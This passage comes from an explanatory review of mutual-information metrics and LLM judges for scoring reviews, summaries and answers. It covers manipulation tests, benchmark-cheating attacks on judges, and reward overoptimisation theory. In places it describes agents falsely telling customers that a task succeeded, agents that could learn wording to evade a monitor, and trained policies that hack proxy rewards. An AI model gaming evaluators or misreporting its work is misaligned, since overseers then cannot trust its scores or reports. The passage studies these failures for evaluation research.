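| GEM | Shannon | Direct | Token | Model's token probabilities |
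| TVD-MI | Total variation | Contrast with unrelated references | Whole text | Model decides whether the source is the same |
| Statement-level metric | Total variation | Contrast with unrelated references | Statement | Model decides whether the candidate supports the statement |

A direct estimate requires the size of the ratio $r$. A contrastive estimate, which Xu and colleagues call variational, needs only a judge that can tell matched pairs from unrelated ones, although for Shannon information the ideal judge's answers also depend on the size of $r$. Two measures, two estimation methods and three workable pairings of text unit and prediction give the framework twelve combinations, only three of which existed before.

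Some combinations of these choices can score individual answers very badly. One direct estimate of total-variation information gives each matched pair a score of $\tfrac12|1-1/r|$. The average over many pairs is correct, but each score measures how far a pair departs from chance in either direction. A candidate that strongly supports the reference, with $r=8$, scores 0.44, while one that strongly contradicts it, with $r=1/8$, scores 3.5. This may be why the combination often correlated negatively with human ratings.

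Contrastive estimates of Shannon information have a different weakness, which is that one mistake can outweigh a correct match. Their score is $1+\ln r$ for the matched pair, minus $r$ for the unrelated pair. When a model rates the ratio $r$ on a scale from 1/8 to 8, as in some of Xu and colleagues' tests, a matched pair rated 8 adds about 3.1 points, while an unrelated pair mistakenly rated 8 subtracts 8. Under total variation, a single yes-or-no judgment about whole texts can change the score by at most 1.

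Under the data-processing inequality, splitting a text into statements can lose information but cannot add any. Xu and colleagues accept the possible loss because language models tend to judge single facts more reliably than long passages.

### How much information a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo prefer total variation partly because of a theorem about worst cases. Suppose an auditor has $N$ pairs of texts and wants to certify that they share at least a certain amount of information. The auditor knows nothing about the texts beyond which ones recur and how often they occur together. The theorem limits the certified amount, $B$:

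$$B\le\frac{f(m)}{m}+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)f(0),\qquad m=2kN^2$$

The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta-1/k$, where $1-\delta$ is the auditor's confidence level and $k$ is any whole number. With $N=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, $m$ is 20 million. The limit for Shannon information is then $\ln m$, or about 16.8 nats. For total variation it is $1-1/m$, or 0.99999995, which allows almost the whole range.

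The proof resembles the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. If the texts are so varied that few recur, the sample looks like one from an artificial distribution with only $m$ possible texts, which cannot contain more than $\ln m$ nats. The auditor needs about 1.65 times as many pairs to raise the limit by one nat, and would need more than $10^{21}$ pairs to raise it to 100 nats.

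GEM's estimates may be good despite the theorem, because its language model encodes knowledge of English and of research papers that the auditor lacks. But the sample alone cannot prove that the estimates are good.

Total variation also does well here partly because its range ends at 1. A detailed review and a barely recognisable one may both score close to 1, while Shannon information could still distinguish them. A high limit doesn't mean that a particular metric will reach it. TVD-MI with a fixed judge has little sampling error, with a standard error of at most about 0.02 for 1,000 independent matched pairs and 1,000 unrelated ones.

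### Reversed claims

Suppose a reviewer consistently reports the opposite of every judgment. No information is lost, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the original review. In the example of the two reviewers, the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 swap, and the total-variation information is still 0.3. But an editor who believed the review as written would make the wrong decision.

Kong and Schoenebeck use the term *permutation strategy* for when all members of a group relabel their judgments. They show that a truthful payment rule that does not rely on prior knowledge of how judgments are related cannot pay an honest group strictly more than a group using this strategy. Without that knowledge, the rule cannot distinguish "good" used as praise from "good" used as a relabeled "bad".

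Any penalty for reversed claims must therefore come from the language model, which has learned how people normally use words. When the statement-level metric checks whether a review supports "the proof is correct", a review that calls the proof wrong should get no credit. TVD-MI is less likely to penalize the reversal, because the reversed review is still clearly about the same paper.

In their tests, Xu and colleagues count a reversed verdict as a degradation that should lower the score, but mutual information gives no reason why it should. A metric that passes does so because its estimate of mutual information differs from the true value in a useful direction.

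### Overlap without value

The data-processing inequality applies only to reworking what a candidate already contains. A reviewer with access to the paper can add new details, such as the number of layers in the network, the dataset names and the layout of the appendix. If the reference mentions the same details, the true shared information rises, even if an editor has no use for them. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that someone could deliberately add as much source-specific detail as possible, and that neither their theory nor their experiments cover this attack. Limiting the score to 1 does not stop such a reviewer from outscoring a better one.

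Lu and colleagues respond by conditioning on a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract. GEM has a version of this kind too, called GEM-S:

$$\text{GEM-S}(x,y)=\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}(y\mid x,z)-\log \Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{LLM}}(y\mid z)$$

Both terms are conditioned on the synopsis $z$, so a candidate that only repeats it adds nothing. Under Lu and colleagues' assumptions, this conditioning preserves the guaranteed advantage of careful reading over skimming but removes the advantage of skimming over doing nothing. The designer can also expand the synopsis, as Xu and colleagues do by adding a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors state, so that the score depends more on the reviewer's own criticism.

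This remedy works only if the synopsis leaves out part of the paper, because the theory assumes that the candidate and the reference are independent once the task is known. If the synopsis were the entire paper, the true conditional information would be zero for every review, including the best. A useful synopsis contains what a lazy reviewer would repeat and omits what a careful one would discover, but designers have no formula for separating the two. A review can still get credit for details from the appendix if the synopsis omits them.

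### Insights missing from the reference

A reviewer who finds a fatal error in a proof gets no credit for it if the reference doesn't mention it or anything related to it. Reporting the error doesn't lower the true shared information either, so an honest reviewer who has already found it has no reason to hide it. But reviewers have less incentive to look for such errors. If only one reviewer in ten would check the proof, an hour spent on points that most reviewers raise will usually bring a higher score than an hour spent checking it.

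Adding references of the same kind does not solve this problem. The statement-level metric averages over references, so using five instead of one makes the score less noisy but does not change the expected credit for a rare insight.

Xu and colleagues suggest richer references, such as the joint view of an expert panel, references produced through debate or critique, or the combined answers of several language models. A panel that had found the error would credit a candidate that also found it, but would cost more than a single review. Combined model answers are cheaper, but they may undermine the comparison. In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues warn that references must include original information from people. If every reference came from GPT-4o, the metric might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

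## Testing metrics with degraded and inflated answers

A manipulation can raise a mutual-information metric's average score by up to twice the estimation error, and that error may be large for manipulated texts. In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues therefore altered existing answers in ways that should lower the score, or at least not raise it, and compared the scores before and after. They ran the same test on LLM judges and also measured how well each metric agreed with human ratings.

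### Twelve alterations

The answers came from seven datasets. Three contain peer reviews: 300 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (a machine-learning conference), 534 student reviews from Wu and Hartline's study, and 165 student reviews of project proposals. Two contain summaries, 800 from SummEval and 50 from SPACE. The last two contain answers to questions, 320 from LFQA-E and 400 from MedAESQA, which covers medicine. Xu and colleagues calculated correlations on the four datasets that include human ratings of individual answers, which are both sets of student reviews, SummEval and MedAESQA. When altering answers, they used only about 200 from each of the larger datasets.

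| Alteration | Type | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Degradation | An answer to a different task takes its place |
| Sentence deletion | Degradation | Every other sentence disappears |
| Deletion and completion | Degradation | The same, but a language model fills the gaps from the remaining text |
| Surface report | Degradation | A language model writes a new answer from limited material, such as a paper's abstract |
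| Extreme compression | Degradation | The answer shrinks to about a tenth of its length |
| Opinion flip | Degradation | "Accept" becomes "reject", with structure and vocabulary unchanged |
| Rephrasing | Manipulation | A language model rewrites the answer in a set style |
| Filler | Manipulation | Every answer gains the same empty sentences |
| Positive shift | Manipulation | The tone becomes more favourable |
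| Negative shift | Manipulation | The tone becomes less favourable |
| Hedging | Manipulation | "The method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit" |
| Exaggeration | Manipulation | "A reasonable approach" becomes "a groundbreaking contribution" |

Some alterations apply only to certain tasks (an opinion flip needs a verdict to reverse), so each metric underwent 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A metric passes a degradation test if its average score falls significantly, at the 5 per cent level of a paired t-test, and a manipulation test if its average does not rise significantly. With 200 answers, an average change is significant if it exceeds about 0.12 standard deviations of the individual changes, so a very small rise can make a metric fail a manipulation test.

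To compare the size of changes across metrics with different scales, Xu and colleagues use the *standardised mean difference*:

$$d=\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma'^2+\sigma^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original scores, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are those of the altered answers' scores. If scores are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.25 lifts an average answer to about the 60th percentile of the original scores, and a $d$ of 1 lifts it to the 84th.

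### Correlation and resistance side by side

The first four columns of figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings. The last two count failures, so lower is better.

| Metric | Student reviews (Wu and Hartline) | Student reviews (proposals) | SummEval | MedAESQA | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Successful manipulations, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 | 5 | 19 |
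| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.452 | 0.208 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |

The judges' scores agree best with human ratings, but more than half of the manipulations raise them. No manipulation inflates the statement-level metric, which also misses the fewest degradations. ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore perform poorly, and each correlates negatively with human ratings on at least one dataset. In Wu and Hartline's student reviews, reversing the verdict raises BLEU by 0.63 standard deviations and ROUGE-L by 0.28.

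Xu and colleagues describe the statement-level metric as "competitive" on correlation with human ratings. That is true among mutual-information metrics, since it has the highest correlation of the twelve on SummEval and MedAESQA, but it is generous in comparison with judges. Across four judges and four datasets, the metric has the higher correlation in one of 16 comparisons, against GPT-4o-mini on MedAESQA. Its average correlation is 0.28, while the judges' averages lie between 0.42 and 0.48. On Wu and Hartline's reviews its correlation is less than half that of any judge, and on SummEval it is lower than even BERTScore's, which is 0.252. GEM matches Claude Haiku 4.5 on Wu and Hartline's reviews but has a far lower correlation than every judge on SummEval.

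Part of the gap may be noise. Xu and colleagues identify three sources of noise in their metric: the model's yes-or-no decisions, the way it splits a reference into statements, and the choice of unrelated references. They suggest repeating each step and averaging the results. Another part of the gap probably arises because SummEval's raters also judged fluency and coherence, which a count of supported statements largely does not measure. Averaging would not close that part of the gap, and whether it should be closed depends on what the metric should measure.

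### What raises a judge's score

Counting the failures by type of manipulation reveals a pattern that the totals conceal:

| Manipulation | Successful tests across the four judges |
|---|---|
| Hedging | 20 of 20 |
| Exaggeration | 19 of 20 |
| Rephrasing | 22 of 28 |
| Positive shift | 8 of 12 |
| Negative shift | 7 of 12 |
| Filler | 7 of 28 |

On Wu and Hartline's reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose by 0.13 standard deviations under hedging, exaggeration and plain rephrasing alike. Hedging and exaggeration are opposites, so a preference for confident or cautious claims cannot explain both results. In all three cases a language model rewrote a student's prose, and judges most likely score the rewrites higher for their polish, whatever their stance. GPT-4o-mini also favors praise, and a positive shift raised its scores by between 1.09 and 1.74 standard deviations on the three sets of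 reviews.

Filler had surprisingly little effect, given how often researchers warn that judges favour long answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that also found a negligible bias toward length. People may be more susceptible. In Goldberg and colleagues' trial, a padded review beat an original with probability 0.64, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.5 if ratings are normally distributed. The largest rise from filler on Wu and Hartline's reviews was 0.30, for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is rough because Goldberg and colleagues' padding nearly tripled the reviews' length, but human raters would plainly fail this manipulation test.

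On the same student reviews, deleting every other sentence lowered Sonnet's score by 0.43 standard deviations and the statement-level score by 0.25. A student graded by Sonnet therefore loses about three times as much by leaving out half the content as they gain by exaggerating. But the student can exaggerate with almost no effort and without leaving anything out, so their best strategy is to write a full review and exaggerate it.

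### One model in two roles

A better language model does not explain the mutual-information metrics' resistance to manipulation, because Xu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both with these metrics and as a direct judge. Of 30 manipulations, 20 succeeded when the model rated answers directly, and none succeeded when it supplied the yes-or-no decisions for TVD-MI and the statement-level metric.

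Suppose a student writes "the base case is missing" in a review, and a language model turns this into a more elegant sentence with the same content. A judge asked about quality may reasonably prefer the new version. The statement-level metric measures only whether the review supports the reference's statement that the base case is missing, which both versions do.

This control shows that the statement-level metric's robustness comes from its design, but not which part of the design produces it. The statement-level metric differs from the judge in its question, its unit of text and its use of unrelated references. Asking about single statements might produce most of the robustness even without subtracting support for unrelated references. A test of plain statement overlap would have shown whether it does. Xu and colleagues ran the alterations on only three of their twelve combinations because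 running all twelve would have taken too much computation.

### Earlier tests of GEM

Xu and colleagues had already used this procedure on a smaller scale in their 2024 paper on GEM. They took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and three human reviews of each, using one as the candidate and two as references. They applied three degradations and three manipulations and compared GEM with a GPT-4o judge. GEM-S is the version of GEM that discounts information already in the reviewed paper's abstract.

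| Alteration | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deletion and completion | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Filler | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The figures are standardised mean differences. The judge penalises missing sentences much more heavily than GEM does, but it scores a fluent review by a model given only the abstract higher than one by a person who had the paper. GEM-S penalises that review most, as it was designed to. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded A, B or C, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.537 with the grades, compared with 0.479 for GEM-S and 0.431 for GEM. GEM's correlation was only 0.300 without the step that rewrites texts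 in a standard style.

The same paper used GEM to rank language models as reviewers. Larger models in a family tended to score higher, which is some evidence that the metric tracks ability. Several large models also scored above the human reviewers, but the human reviewers scored highest when the researchers discounted strengths and weaknesses that authors had already stated in the papers under review. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat the authors' claims, while people leave them out to save effort. If so, plain GEM gives considerable credit for this repetition.

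GEM passed the rephrasing test in 2024 but failed it on the ICLR 2026 reviews, where rephrasing raised its scores. The rise was small, at 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Sonnet and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. The rephrasing instruction had changed modestly between the two tests. Xu and colleagues think the newer instruction was stronger because it let the language model reorganise the review as well as improve its wording.

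### TVD-MI under attack

Robertson and Koyejo instructed GPT-4o-mini to do each task in about 30 ways and compared the results. Some of the instructions were to answer faithfully or change only the style, and others were to distort the facts or make as little effort as possible. The tasks came from ten datasets: two for translation, seven for summarisation and one for peer review. GPT-4o-mini was also the LLM judge and the model that decides, for TVD-MI, whether two texts share a source.

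They report an AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of faithful answers scores higher than a pair in which one answer is distorted or lazy. Chance is 0.5. For the attacks, they changed the surface of summaries from one dataset, Reddit TIFU:

| Change to the text | TVD-MI | Judge with the source | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | – |
| Letter case | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
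| Formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Padding characters | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Inserted codes | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Robertson and Koyejo report in their abstract that TVD-MI scores range from 0.70 to 0.77 under attack. In their detailed results, the attacked scores range from 0.71 to 0.76, and the abstract's range matches the scores for unaltered text in nine of the ten datasets. Scores from the judge with access to the source range from 0.54 to 0.67.

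TVD-MI is clearly ahead in every row, but it was also ahead before the attacks. Averaged over the four changes, both it and the judge with the source lose about 0.04. The experiment is therefore better evidence that TVD-MI separates these answers well than that attacks harm it less. TVD-MI is more robust in the worst case, where it loses 0.065 and the judge loses 0.119. Whether it separates answers better than the judge also depends on the model. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the source separated good answers from bad ones more widely than TVD-MI did on both datasets they tried.

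TVD-MI's scores rose by 0.03 to 0.11 under all four attacks. Xu and colleagues count any significant rise as a failure, so TVD-MI would have failed at least some of these tests. The judge with the source would have passed all four because its scores stayed level or fell, even though the inserted codes left it almost unable to tell good answers from bad. A test for a rise in the average score can miss a loss of discrimination, and vice versa.

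### Passing by being insensitive

A metric passes a manipulation test when the researchers find no significant rise in its scores. A metric that gave every answer the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests. One that returned random numbers would pass 28 or 29 on average, since a test at the 5 per cent level finds a false rise about once in twenty times. The degradation tests would rule out both metrics, because the constant one would fail all 37 and the random one about 35.

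Noise can also determine whether a real metric passes. On Wu and Hartline's reviews, filler raised GEM's score by 0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, so Xu and colleagues count GEM as failing. TVD-MI rose by 0.05 with a margin of 0.14, and the statement-level metric rose by 0.05 with a margin of 0.06, so both passed. All three scores rose by almost the same amount, and GEM failed mainly because its changes were measured more precisely.

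TVD-MI is the clearest case of a metric that resists manipulation partly because it responds weakly to content. It failed 15 degradation tests, including five of the seven that used extreme compression. On MedAESQA, the compressed answers scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the full ones. TVD-MI also missed two of the three opinion flips. Both results fit what it measures, since a short or reversed review can still identify its subject. Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review figures are consistent with this, with faithful reviews averaging 0.901 on TVD-MI, low-effort reviews 0.894, and reviews by real conference reviewers 0.818.

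The statement-level metric passed 34 of the 37 degradation tests, so insensitivity cannot explain why it passed every manipulation test. When the program failed to generate an altered answer, it used the original instead. These unchanged answers reduce the measured effect of an alteration, which makes manipulation tests easier to pass and degradation tests harder.

The same problem has appeared in research on judges of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in records of a simulated support desk and counted how many a judge with 14 billion parameters flagged. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply still flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on their type. Its input was identical to that of the faultless run, so it could not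 have detected them, and it flagged many faultless runs too.

Mohammadi corrects the judge's score by subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean runs, which reduces the score to zero. A judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply scored 0.69 on these faults, while one told to check each step scored 1.00. The wording of the task therefore mattered a lot even when the judge had all the evidence.

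The opposite error is to count only how often a judge wrongly passes a failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that approve failed customer-service runs because the agent sounds successful. In one run, a booking attempt returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A judge with general instructions passed the run. Quinn and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions, using runs whose true outcomes they knew.

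Of 52 failed runs, the judge passed 9 with the general instructions and 6 with the revised ones. That is a drop of three runs, or a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the judge as passing failed runs roughly half as often. The improvement in overall agreement with the true outcomes was not statistically significant. With either set of instructions, the judge recognised only two of the ten successful runs. A judge that failed every run would be useless, yet it would have no false passes and an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 77 per cent under the revised instructions. The cases still illustrate a real weakness, but a low rate of false passes means little unless the judge also recognises successful runs.

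*A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes this a general requirement for judges, because a judge can be stable and free of every known surface bias and still fail to detect a change in what it should measure. The paper uses much finer edits than deleting half the sentences. For example, it widens the claim that a method may improve performance "in this basin" to "all basins", or keeps the scope and removes the hedge. A metric that detects a missing paragraph may not detect changes this small.

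### Whether the altered answers are really worse

The tests also assume that each alteration does what its label claims. This is most doubtful for surface reports, because they account for 16 of the four judges' 24 degradation failures and all three failures of the statement-level metric. The label is reasonable for a conference review, because someone who has read only the abstract knows less than someone who has read the paper. For question answering, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the surface report from the question alone, which is all that the task provides. The report is therefore a capable model's own answer to the question, and may be no worse than the other system's answer it is compared with.

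Sonnet scored these new answers 1.18 standard deviations higher on MedAESQA and 0.69 higher on LFQA-E. GPT-5-mini, from a different developer, gave rises of 1.01 and 0.51, so a model's preference for its own family's writing is not the main cause. Xu and colleagues treat the rises as errors in the wrong direction, but the rises may be correct if Haiku's answers were better than the originals. In that case, the metrics that showed no change missed an improvement. Without the two surface-report tests for question answering, the statement-level metric fails 1 of 35 tests and Sonnet fails 2, so they perform about equally on degradations.

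Some of the 22 successful rephrasings may also be real improvements, if the metric should measure how easy an answer is to understand as well as how much information it contains. Hedging is harder to defend as an improvement because it weakens the reviewer's verdict and tells the reader less. The strongest evidence against the judges is therefore that all four rewarded hedging on every dataset.

Xu and colleagues report no human ratings of the altered answers. Such ratings would help most with surface reports, where a doctor could check whether the new medical answers are worse. They would help less with filler and polish, which can mislead people too, and there the researchers have good reason to rely on what they know they added.

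### Adversaries that search

The twelve alterations are fixed in advance, and the manipulation test measures only their average effect, so it can miss gains available to an optimiser that tries many versions and keeps the best. Suppose rewriting an answer doesn't change its score on average, but the scores of individual rewrites are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The metric would pass the test. However, someone who sees the scores of ten rewrites and submits the highest would gain about 0.46 on average, because the largest of ten normal draws is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation and call for tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score.

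Searches of this kind have badly fooled LLM judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports an attack on three chatbot benchmarks in which a language model chose the better of two answers or graded them. The attackers' "model" returned the same text whatever the user asked. It had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and similarly high results on the other two benchmarks. The attackers assumed that they could not see the benchmark's questions, so the text did not depend on knowing them. Xu and colleagues tried much milder manipulations, so their figures of 18 to 26 successes should be read as a lower limit on what a determined adversary could achieve.

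That attack is two years old and its exact text may no longer work, but later studies have not found judges safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a range of attacks and defences and found judges vulnerable both when they score one answer and when they compare two. How well judges resisted attacks depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, so a developer who changes either needs to test the judge again.

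Nobody has searched as hard for weaknesses in the statement-level metric. All twelve alterations rework an existing answer or replace it with a thinner one. They don't test the most obvious way to exploit the metric, which is to go back to the source and collect extra details that a reference is likely to mention. The data-processing inequality does not rule out this strategy.

In agent monitoring, a good result on ordinary data can easily hide this kind of gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines more than 11,000 agent runs for cases where the agent failed but claimed success. On one of its two benchmarks, such claims made up between 3 and 48 per cent of failures, depending on the type of task. LLM judges found few of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents in commercial use, adds that agreement with human preferences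 does not show which errors a judge misses.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge, for the same amount of human checking. It is fast and accurate on current agent runs. But it recognises false claims by their vocabulary, so an agent trained to avoid detection could learn to use different words without completing any more tasks.

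## What happens when a metric is optimised

A training process can find errors in a metric that Xu and colleagues' fixed alterations did not exploit. The damage depends on how extensively the process searches and what kind of errors the metric makes.

### How much optimisation a correlation can bear

Best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, is the easiest case to calculate. If quality and score are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, an answer that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 100 scores is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen answer's quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, half the gain from a perfect metric.

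Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, express the same rule in terms of noise. If the score is quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal, the share of any rise in score that consists of real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When a metric's correlation with quality is 0.5, a quarter of the gain in score reflects a real gain in quality. In units where quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about five points above average, but its quality is about 1.25 points above average.

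Gains diminish as the sample grows. The middle column below gives the *KL divergence* of the selected answers from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection raises a selected answer's probability. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in quality at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.25 |
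| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.93 |

In this model, the gain never turns into a loss, however many answers the developer samples. But this assumes that the error stays normal and independent of quality even among the most extreme answers, and a correlation measured on ordinary answers gives almost no information about extreme ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. Almost all the highest scores then come from very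 large errors. The theorem concerns selection by a threshold, but best-of-$n$ sampling with a large $n$ has much the same effect.

A metric's correlation with quality is a poor guide to what happens when the metric is optimised, as two hypothetical metrics show. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each metric is quality plus an independent error. The first metric's error is normally distributed. The second metric's error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. The two errors have the same variance, so both metrics have a correlation of 0.76 with quality.

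| Answers selected by score | Gain in quality, normal error | Gain in quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A researcher who checked the best tenth of answers would see no difference between the metrics. Under stricter selection, the gain from the second metric is roughly $3/t$, where $t$ is the threshold, so it halves when the threshold doubles.

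The usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model does not reliably prevent this. With the second metric, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. If training makes such errors occur once in a thousand answers, the average score rises by 1.5 points, because errors of that size average 1,500. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The other 999 answers in every thousand are unchanged, so average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, some policy always reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises quality without limit.

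They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were those of a smaller model on random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the average score much with little divergence. Using the best string in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average by about 0.02 points and produce 13.35 nats of divergence, as much as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers. These results are reassuring about those two models, although 16,000 texts are too few to show much about errors rarer than one in 16,000.

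A score with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy upper tail. This gives TVD-MI and the statement-level metric, whose scores never exceed 1, an advantage over GEM, whose scores have no fixed maximum. But limiting the size of errors does not prevent overoptimisation. Suppose a metric is perfect except that one answer in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points. Best-of-100 sampling then raises quality by 2.27 standard deviations, but best-of-1,000 raises it by only 1.37, because 63 per cent of samples that large contain the phrase.

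### A bound from correlation and distance

*Correlated Proxies* examines what a correlation guarantees without any assumption about the shape of the errors. It calls a proxy reward $\tilde R$ *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r>0$ over the states and actions that a base policy produces, where the base policy might be the model before reinforcement learning. Such a proxy is *hackable* if an optimal policy for it has a lower true reward than the base policy. An r-correlated proxy can be badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows, whereas unhackability as defined by Skalse and colleagues in general requires a perfect copy of the true ranking.

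Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\mu_\pi$ for the *occupancy measure*, which records how often $\pi$ takes each action in each state. For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}\right)$$

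Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It is 1 less than the average ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, where the average is taken over actions drawn from the new policy.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy, in standardised units, into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving a distance $\chi^2$ from the base policy raises the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy must come from the true reward, and dividing by $r$ converts that rise into units of true reward.

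The bound gives a weak guarantee for best-of-$n$ sampling on a single prompt. The distance is $\chi^2=n^2/(2n-1)-1$, or 1/3 for the better of two answers. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.13 standard deviations from the better of two, while the actual gain is 0.28 if quality is also normally distributed. At this correlation, the bound guarantees no gain beyond the best of five. A guaranteed gain requires a correlation above 0.67 for the best of 10 and above 0.93 for the best of 100. The LLM judges in Xu and colleagues' tests had correlations that averaged below 0.5. They may still select good answers from a large sample, but their correlations alone are not enough to prove it.

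The bound also suggests using the proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as a training objective. If the right-hand side of the bound stays above zero, the true reward has improved. The $\chi^2$ penalty discourages unusual behaviour much more strongly than the KL penalty. An answer that has become a thousand times more common contributes 999 to the $\chi^2$ average but only 6.9 to the KL average.

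*Correlated Proxies* reports tests in five environments, including these three. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy favoured low spending on insulin over the patient's health. For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The figures are true rewards, where higher is better, and those for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

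| Policy | Traffic | Diabetes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

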